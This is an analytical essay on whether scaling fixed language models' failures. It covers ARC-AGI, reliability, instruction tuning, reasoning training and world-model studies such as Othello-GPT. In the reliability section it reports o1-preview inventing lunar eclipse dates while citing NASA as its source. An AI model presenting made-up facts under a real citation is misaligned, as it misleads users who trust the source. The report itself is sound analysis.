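Early in 2025 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, accused Marcus of criticising failures that developers had already overcome. Marcus had asked ChatGPT some questions, found mistakes, and concluded that the excitement about AGI was an example of the madness of crowds. But he had used the free version, which ran on GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from May 2024. Todd paid $20 a month for o1, a reasoning model.

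Marcus had asked GPT-4o for a table of American states with their population, area and median household income, and it left out several states. Todd reported that o1 listed all fifty and could add a column for population density. Marcus had also asked how many vowels were in the names of Canadian provinces. Todd, who admitted that he was running out of patience, asked about the American states instead and got a good answer. He conceded that the tables probably still contained some errors, and he agreed with Marcus that AI agents didn't yet work well.

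Todd was right about the tables. A free model's mistake is fair evidence about what most users get, but it is weak evidence about the limits of the technology if a better model from the same company doesn't make the same mistake. But his own test covered only a few questions, and he had no reason to think they were typical.

The two of them discussed it on Twitter afterwards and, by Todd's account, smoothed things over. Marcus had already answered this type of charge in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his reply to a piece by the journalist Casey Newton. There he repeated his distinction between particular examples and general problems. He accepted that models could by then answer the examples he and Davis had published in 2020, which he presumed were in the training data, but he insisted that none of the areas of weakness had been "remotely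 robustly solved".

The charge that Marcus moves the goalposts is therefore partly unfair. He has named much the same subjects since 2019, and Davis's eclipse questions show that a weakness in one of them can last for years. It is also reasonable to keep looking for new weaknesses in a system if its developers claim that it is generally intelligent, since people don't agree on what general intelligence includes. But Marcus gave no error rate at which he would call a problem "robustly solved".

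In 2023, a forum member who doubted Marcus suggested that if some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark on which successive models keep struggling.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, are a good candidate for such a benchmark. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. People can usually do this without special knowledge, and the foundation keeps some puzzles off the internet so models can't learn the answers in advance.

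The best score by a model on version 2 rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

In March 2026 the foundation released version 3, which replaces the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In the foundation's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September.

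Marcus could have predicted the fall to almost zero, since a new kind of puzzle exposed a weakness that high scores on the old kind had hidden. The recovery fits Alexander's account better, and it took about six months, much less than the year or two he had asked readers in 2022 to wait.

The September score depends partly on the harness, the software that passes the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the fairest one for comparing models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game. The foundation did not claim that either result made the model an AGI.

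ARC-AGI also can't settle the argument about common sense. Its puzzles are abstract, so a model could master them and still be wrong about eclipses or kiwis. Its designers looked for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so models should score low at first. Later scores are more informative because they show how long each weakness lasted.

### Reliability

Marcus cared about reliability at least as much as about ability. In 2022 he said the core problem was that these systems weren't "stable or trustworthy", and that he would be very surprised if GPT-4 were any different. A model can set a record on a hard test and still be wrong a third of the time, so a rising best score doesn't show that models have become reliable.

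In one of his problems, Davis asked o1-preview how many total lunar eclipses there were between Jules Verne's death and Neil Armstrong's Moon landing. The model got both dates right, then gave a list of eclipses, citing a NASA web page as its source. When Davis checked, the eclipse dates bore no relation to NASA's. A user who trusted the citation would have had no warning that the list was invented, and the correct dates at the start would have made it more convincing.

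METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures reliability and ability together. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called the model's time horizon. It also estimates the length that the model completes 80 per cent of the time, which is always shorter.

A simple assumption gives a rough idea of the gap. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, the length of task that it completes with probability p is

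t(p) = t(0.5) × ln p / ln 0.5

where t(0.5) is its ordinary time horizon. For p = 0.8 this comes to about a third of the ordinary horizon. METR put the ordinary horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026. On this assumption, the model would complete four out of five tasks of a little under four hours. To succeed 99 times in 100, it would need tasks of about ten minutes.

These shorter horizons are also growing. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which is close to other recent estimates for the ordinary horizon. If both keep growing at the same rate, models will become dependable on tasks they used to fail, but there will always be longer tasks that they sometimes complete but often fail.

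## Was it scale that removed the failures?

Size is the best explanation for the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because OpenAI changed little else. Size explains less of the later improvements, because OpenAI also changed its models' training data, its training methods and how much the models wrote before answering. It also stopped publishing the models' sizes.

In his first post on Astral Codex Ten, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", Alexander credited size alone. He predicted that OpenAI would fix DALL-E 2's mistakes with a successor that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different".

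### What OpenAI changed before the 2022 retest

Alexander thought the model he retested was a bigger version of GPT-3, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it was. He was probably using text-davinci-002. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) uses OpenAI's documentation to trace which earlier models it was built from.

| Model | Starting point | What OpenAI did |
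|---|---|---|
| davinci, the original GPT-3 | None | Trained 175 billion parameters to predict text |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Instruction tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Training on text and billions of lines of program code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning |

The documentation didn't explain how code-davinci-002's training differed from GPT-3's, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's size. OpenAI later classed code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 as GPT-3.5, a name it had not used publicly by June 2022. Alexander and Marcus both thought they were arguing about a version of GPT-3.

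In tests by Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-001 on most tasks. OpenAI tuned both models by the same method, so the gain probably came from text-davinci-002's starting model. That model had learned from program code, and it may or may not have been larger.

The tuning did little to raise the scores. It made text-davinci-002 better than code-davinci-002 at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and at working out what a pronoun refers to, but similar or worse at most other tasks. On one test about opinions in laptop reviews, code-davinci-002 scored 93 per cent and text-davinci-002 scored 86, though Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples.

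But tuning did change how the models responded to questions. The original GPT-3 often gave no usable answer when Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of a prompt. It had replied to Marcus and Davis's question about the dry cleaner with "I have a lot of clothes", which is a plausible next sentence in a story. A model that has learned to answer questions could get the question right without knowing anything more about dry cleaning.

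A new tuned model may also explain the sudden improvement that made Gary Smith suspect OpenAI of correcting answers by hand. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, GPT-3 at first answered a question about a meaningless correlation by talking about krill prices and North Korean mobile phones. When Smith tried again in March 2022, it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. OpenAI released the tuned model text-davinci-002 that month.

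### How instruction tuning works

Pinker objected in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that GPT-3's designers had built it to extrapolate text, whereas people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions. OpenAI's own researchers saw a similar problem. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wrote that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. With the help of 40 contractors, they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps:

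1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely.

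The reward model gives each answer a number. If answers A and B receive r_A and r_B, the estimated probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being ranked above the other, and an output that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' rankings.

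Ouyang and colleagues called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by a simpler method, without the third step. That model learned to imitate answers written by people and earlier models' answers that contractors had rated seven out of seven.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

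This fits poorly with Alexander's title, since tuning did more to please these raters than a hundredfold increase in size. But the raters' preference doesn't show that the small model reasoned better. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half asked the model to generate text such as a short story. Tuning also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and common sense, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in more of the original training.

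On some tasks size mattered far more than tuning. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when the prompt included written feedback. Its results, by approximate model size, were:

| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
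| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Only the largest models did this at all well, and tuning them didn't help.

Separating the two effects is hard because a larger model may also be better at guessing what the user wants. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), argued that when a bigger model scores higher, people tend to conclude that it has become better at the task, when it may partly be better at recognising which task they mean. On most tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller, did after further training on the task. GPT-3 usually saw fewer examples, so the comparison isn't equal, but a small network with suitable training could clearly acquire some abilities that had seemed to need a huge one.

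### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, computing power, data and training method from its technical report, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI first trained it to predict text, a stage called pre-training, and then used reinforcement learning from human ratings.

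Some of OpenAI's results support Alexander. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent before it was trained on human ratings and 74.0 per cent afterwards, so it had evidently learned to answer them in pre-training. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such an accurate prediction would be surprising if GPT-4 had depended on some new mechanism.

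These results are evidence that more pre-training helps, which can mean more or better data as well as a larger network. Still, GPT-4 passed all fifteen of Alexander's prompts in a forum test in March 2023, 18 months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. So the failures that Alexander and Marcus argued about most directly disappeared without the methods that came later.

### Thinking step by step about a dead cow

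In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised text-davinci-002's score from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The model was the same in both tests, so neither size nor training can explain the gain.

The phrase helps because a network of this kind does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. Writing out the steps before answering lets it do more calculation, and each intermediate result becomes part of the text it can use for the next step.

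Marcus suspected that the phrase would work for only some kinds of problem, and the model's answer that Sally's dead cow would be alive again in nine months supported him. Davis tried several variations and published them in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. When he asked about "that exact same cow", the answer was still nine months. When he specified that Bess the cow must literally eat grass and give milk, the model described her being buried and decomposing, then referred to her resurrection on Judgment Day.

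The question caused some of the trouble, because asking when a cow will be alive again assumes that it will be. When Davis asked whether Bess would ever be alive again, the model correctly answered no. Ouyang and colleagues had already listed failing to notice a false premise among InstructGPT's simple mistakes. But the model's answer to a variation about milk is harder to excuse. Bess used to give seven gallons a day, and Davis asked how much she would give in the week after her death. The model said that logically she would give none, and mathematically she would give 49 gallons.

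In another test, Davis listed the members of two clubs and asked who belonged to the Black club but not the Green one. The model copied both lists correctly, then named Carol and left out Bob. Its steps looked sensible, but the answer was wrong, and a simple program could have caught the error.

### How developers train reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models use such programs to train them. OpenAI has published few details of how it trained o1, which it released in September 2024, or o3, which it announced that December. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. In outline:

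1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a coding task with tests.
2. It writes several complete attempts, including the reasoning.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes the text of the better attempts more likely and that of the worse ones less likely.

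DeepSeek compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt i has reward r_i, its weight in training is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns most from problems it sometimes solves.

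This doesn't require people to write example answers, as the first step of instruction tuning does. DeepSeek applied it to a model that had so far learned only to predict text. The model's score on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent with no change in the number of parameters, so this improvement did not come from size.

The method suits mathematics and programming better than Marcus's questions about everyday life, because a program can check a sum but can't easily check whether a lawyer would wear a bathing suit to court. Rewarding the final answer can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct result. Training on checkable problems may improve reasoning in general, but that claim needs separate evidence.

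### Computing power spent on an answer

A model's size stays the same after training, but the computing power it uses on an answer depends on how much it writes. For a network with N parameters that all take part in the calculation, a common approximation for an answer of T pieces of text is

operations per answer ≈ 2 × N × T

A 175-billion-parameter model needs about 70 trillion operations to write 200 pieces of text. A 20-billion-parameter model is less than an eighth of the size, but it needs about 400 trillion operations, nearly six times as many, to write 10,000 pieces.

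OpenAI reported that o1's results improved with more reinforcement learning and when it used more computing power to answer. The company later increased both about tenfold for o3 and reported further gains. Whether this counts as scaling depends on the definition. o3's gains support the scaling hypothesis in one respect, because the hypothesis includes computing power, but they don't support the claim in Alexander's title that size fixes mistakes.

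### The dispute over diminishing returns

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed larger models, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall".

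Marcus felt vindicated. He told Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that people had dismissed him when he wrote about diminishing returns in 2022, but that companies were now finding that more data didn't solve the underlying problems and that their big training runs weren't giving the results they expected.

The scaling laws always implied diminishing returns, in one sense. By Kaplan and colleagues' figures, each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by only about 16 per cent, so each improvement takes a far larger increase in size than the one before, even if the law holds perfectly. To show a worse problem, the reports from November 2024 would have had to establish that the loss had stopped following this curve, or that further cuts in the loss had stopped bringing useful abilities, and they established neither.

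OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. In OpenAI's own tests, it answered 62.5 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 15.0 per cent for o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. It scored 36.7 per cent on competition mathematics, well above GPT-4o's 9.3 per cent but far below o3-mini's 87.3 per cent. More pre-training had improved both knowledge and mathematics, but reasoning training had improved mathematics much more cheaply.

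When GPT-5 followed in August 2025, many users were disappointed. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and saw it as further evidence that scaling had stalled. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It thought OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to put extra reinforcement learning into a smaller model. If so, neither GPT-5's faults nor its successes are evidence of how well a much larger model would have done. OpenAI's choice still suggests that larger pre-training runs had become a less effective use of computing power at the time.

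The large gains of 2026 show that progress continued after the reports of a plateau. Epoch AI expected a later generation of models to be trained with more computing power than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from larger networks.

### Do code tools make a system neurosymbolic?

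Marcus has since said his main claim in 2022 was that pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. Critics answer that his claim at the time was broader. His Nautilus essay was about deep learning as a whole, and reasoning models are still built with deep learning.

The word "pure" fits the 2022 texts. Marcus promised to admit he was wrong if GPT-10 met his test and was "just bigger" than GPT-3. In his first reply, he wrote that a big transformer alone would not produce a theory of the world. By that standard, the success of o1 doesn't refute him, because OpenAI added a new kind of training. But limiting the claim to training data narrows it, since "bigger" also covers the size of the network.

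In 2025 Marcus also argued that o3 and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI. Both could write and run Python programs while working on an answer, and running a program is symbol manipulation.

Marcus told Hoffmann about a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but consistently failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so they had never had to produce a final 1. A one-line program that copies its input works for any number, so a language model that writes and runs one doesn't need to have learned the general rule in its own network.

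Critics object that this stretches the word "neurosymbolic" to cover almost any model with access to a computer. A language model decides when to use Python and writes the program itself, using what it learned from examples. Using a calculator doesn't change how a person's brain works. Marcus also told Hoffmann that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is neurosymbolic, although a neural network does most of the predicting.

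But Marcus's usage predates the later successes, so he did not invent it to explain them away. In June 2022 he exempted language models "hybridized with symbolic systems" from his claim and gave Jurassic-X as an example. The Israeli company AI21 had built it by connecting a language model to outside tools such as a calculator and databases. Jurassic-X is much closer to a chatbot that can run Python than to a machine built around logic.

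His reading fits the timing of the improvements less well. On Davis's test, o1-preview scored 90 out of 105 without a code tool, while GPT-4 had scored 58 with one. The models on the NetHack leaderboard also improved greatly without tools. The program that checks answers during training could count as a symbolic component, but it only marks answers and takes no part in the reasoning when someone later uses the model. Tools have made models more capable and more reliable at calculation, but many of the gains in reasoning came without them.

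### What would count as a paradigm shift

In 2022 both men had tried to say what would count as a paradigm shift. Marcus adopted a definition from Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a researcher at Edinburgh, who had described the existing approach in a tweet. Anything outside that description would be a shift. Marcus's example was a language model that was only one component of a larger system, with a memory for storing and looking up symbolic statements. He also thought that scaling and the existing types of neural network almost certainly couldn't "alone" lead to reliable reasoning.

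A system that gives a language model Python, a search engine and a searchable record of its past work comes close to this example. Fox and colleagues' NetHack player had programming tools and such a record. By Marcus's definition, the shift has therefore probably happened, at least in the products people use. A reasoning model without tools is harder to classify because its architecture is familiar and only the training is new.

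This is a low standard for a revolution. A reader commenting on the post asked Marcus whether *Memorizing Transformers*, a paper on transformers with an external memory, already represented a shift. The paper had appeared three months before the debate.

Alexander required a much bigger change before he would call it a shift. He didn't count adding sensors, devices for acting on the world or the ability to handle longer texts. He also suggested that a future AI would not involve a shift if it was not much more different from the models of 2022 than they were from the AIs of 2015. The transformer dates from 2017, so by that comparison an equally important invention would hardly count. Reasoning models keep the transformer and add a training method, so they fall well short of a shift on his terms.

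Many of the recent systems can therefore support either man's forecast about paradigm shifts, depending on whose definition one uses. Under Marcus's definition, they fit his prediction that researchers would need to add something to scale. They fit less well with his expectation that the addition would be symbol manipulation, because reinforcement learning contributed so much. He allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that he might be right that a shift was needed but wrong about what it would be.

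Alexander also gives less credit to size than he once did. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he lists training on human ratings and step-by-step reasoning alongside the transformer as landmark discoveries behind modern language models. That list is hard to reconcile with the description of successive models as bigger "but otherwise basically no different".

### How long a new paradigm might take

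In the same post Alexander argues that AGI could still be near even if language models can't become AGI, because the delay depends on how fundamental the missing discovery is. He expects AGI to use neural networks in any case, because the brain is one, and thinks it will probably use deep learning too. He says skeptics such as Marcus and LeCun usually think the field went wrong later, when it turned to transformers and language models.

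He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last comparable discovery was T years ago, his figures fit the formula

P(waiting more than t further years) = T / (T + t)

| Discovery of comparable importance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
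| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | About 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the first of these percentages, the one-in-four chance of a breakthrough within three to five years. Many people who expect no new paradigm think AGI will arrive in about the same time. He concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to treat the risks of AGI as indefinitely far off.

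The same formula gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years for another discovery like the transformer, or more than 48 for one like deep learning. Alexander's own list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer networks of 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1977, the rule would have given an even chance of the next landmark by 1987, but it took 23 years longer. He thinks progress will be faster than the rule suggests because the number of researchers has grown so much and AI systems may soon speed up the work.

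He also expects little delay between a discovery and its use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up. Developers now have the computing power to enlarge a promising new design quickly. While language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk an alternative. If the improvement stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try out the alternatives they already know.

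That last estimate is much more optimistic than the rest of the argument. It assumes that one of the existing proposals will work, run well on computers built for today's models, and carry on from where those models stopped. Alexander gives no evidence for any of this. But his main point doesn't depend on the estimate, and Marcus doesn't claim to know that the wait will be long. He told Hoffmann that someone would eventually have a better idea, and that it "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more".

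## Do the models that pass have a model of the world?

Marcus's main claim is about how models reach their answers, so right answers alone can't refute it. In his first reply to Alexander, Marcus said he could retire if language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world. He also suggested that OpenAI might have added the questions earlier models had failed to its secret training data.

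Alexander expected world models to form as the deepest layer of pattern-matching. Researchers have since looked for such models, mostly in small networks trained on a single game or city. They found a working model of the game board in one network but no coherent street map in another.

### What a world model should change

Someone who understands Marcus's prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaner's will give the same answer however the story is worded, and will change it if told that a flatmate has collected the clothes. They can also work out what happens if the shop floods, even if they have never read about a flooded dry cleaner's. A language model with a world model should therefore answer consistently across wordings, update correctly when the situation changes, and handle unfamiliar cases.

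A high rate of correct answers doesn't guarantee any of these. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

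### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't state these changes, so the reader has to work out which discs are black or white at any moment.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT on such lists. It received each move as one of 60 "words", with no information about the rules or which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

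Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these activations, here whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, while a nonlinear one can combine them in more complicated ways. The table shows the lowest error rate for each type.

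| Othello-GPT | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The same kind of nonlinear probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information must have come from the network's training rather than from the probe working out the board for itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a linear representation in the network trained on random games by labelling the discs according to whose turn it was instead of by colour.

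A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the board. They chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for it, repeating the step

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activations, L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the size of the step. They made the same change in later layers too, because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

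They did this for 1,000 positions that could occur in a game and 1,000 that could not. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the possible positions and 2.59 for the impossible ones, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The impossible positions matter most because no game in the training data could have contained them, so the network must have been using its internal board to choose moves.

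This is the best evidence for Alexander's conjecture, since the network was trained only to predict the next move. The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But Othello is much more orderly than the world of cows, lawyers and furniture that Marcus asks about. It has 64 squares and a few fixed rules, and the original network had 20 million games to learn them from.

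### Manhattan without a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues used a larger world, the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets of Manhattan. They made lists of directions from the start and end points of real taxi rides. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after varying street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random wandering. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route on 97 per cent of new trips.

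They tested consistency by giving the network two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. The same onward routes are possible after both, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location correct by probe | Consistent at the same place | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% of turns replaced |
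|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The training data for the shortest-route network averaged about 40 directions per trip. If one turn in a hundred is a detour, about a third of trips that long will include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour apparently ruined most of the trips that had one. Yet a probe could usually read the current location from the same network, so a readable location doesn't show that a network has a usable map. For the same reason, Li and colleagues' probes would not have settled the matter for Othello without the editing experiment.

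Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map of the streets from the routes generated by the network trained on random wandering. The map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To rule out occasional random errors as the cause, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's and drew a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

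The verdict on that network is still a little harsh. A pair of routes failed the consistency test if even one of 30 sampled continuations was acceptable after one route and not the other. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as acceptable if each turn had a probability of at least 1 per cent. When they lowered this threshold to 0.01 per cent, the network was consistent 79 per cent of the time and still told different places apart almost perfectly. It also handled detours well, which would matter to a driver.

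Some of the other failures may be due to the networks' design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that making the network deeper substantially improved results on the taxi task, while making it wider hardly helped. Its test trips didn't require planning further ahead than the training trips did, so that poor planning wouldn't be mistaken for a poor map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same streets to test another way of training.

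The kind of training data seems to matter a lot. In Vafa and colleagues' tests of the two Othello networks, the one trained on random games was consistent 98 per cent of the time and the one trained on championship games 0 per cent. Champions avoid bad moves, just as the shortest routes avoid most streets, so their games reveal less about what the rules allow. People also write with a purpose, which might make ordinary text a poor guide to how the world works. But the championship network also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount.

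The same study tested eight large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. Vafa and colleagues then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether various further statements were possible. It gave matching answers to all the statements only 21 per cent of the time. The best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, managed 53 per cent. (The study's text says that no model exceeded 40 per cent, but its table gives the higher figure.)

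They tried five statements for each pair of clue sets, so 21 per cent would mean about 73 per cent agreement on each statement if the answers were independent. Still, three people can sit in three seats in only six ways, and anyone who listed all six would never contradict themselves. GPT-4 could also reason step by step before answering, so its contradictions are good evidence that its success on complete puzzles did not rest on a reliable model of the seats.

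### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would also learn Newton's law.

They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new positions. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

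F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. A planet's mass hardly affects its path, so they supplied two true forces from each test orbit. Within an orbit, only the distance then remained to be taken into account.

Finally, they searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. The search itself worked, because it found the correct law all five times when they applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

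The network didn't need to learn about forces to predict the orbits. The simulated planets followed Kepler's ellipses and didn't pull on one another, so a good description of ellipses was enough. This is a fair defence of the network, but it still means that the network predicted almost perfectly without learning the deeper law, and so couldn't apply that law when the task changed.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around its sun and ten values of the force on it, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the quantity was force. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text must have covered Newton's law many times. In the study's printed example, the squared distance falls from about 728 at one known point to 657 at the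 end, so the force should rise by about 11 per cent. Anyone who guessed that the quantity was gravity could have completed the list with simple arithmetic. But the test covered only five solar systems, and a model that failed to guess what the numbers meant might still have known how to use the law.

The study's Othello results help reconcile it with Li and colleagues' work. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, its boards often had some wrong squares but still implied the right set of legal moves, so it had recovered "enough of" the board for the task it had learned. That partial knowledge also helped with judging which colour had more discs, where training on Othello moves raised a network's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent. This evidence suggests that a network can have part of a world model, and that the gaps appear when a new task needs something the old one didn't.

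### Marcus's chess evidence

In June 2025, Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that the failures in Apple's puzzle study were only part of a deeper problem, the lack of robust models of the world. His essay includes a computer-generated video of two men playing chess, in which one reaches across the board and slides his opponent's pawn sideways. He also cited an illegal queen move by ChatGPT. The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher had written about such problems in 2023, and Marcus asked him to examine the newer o3.

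Chess suits Marcus's argument because the rules are easy to find in books and online, and a program that tracks the board can easily follow them. A model that can recite the rules but breaks them in play has failed to connect the text it was trained on to the position on the board. The video is weaker evidence than ChatGPT's move, since a program that generates plausible footage isn't designed to play chess.

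Critics have replied that people sometimes make illegal moves too, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. One asked why Marcus didn't propose a benchmark to measure progress towards world models. His defenders answered that the argument is based on systematic failure in unfamiliar cases, not a single mistake. That would be a better argument, but it needs error rates, which individual games don't provide. Vafa and colleagues' tests come closer to providing them.

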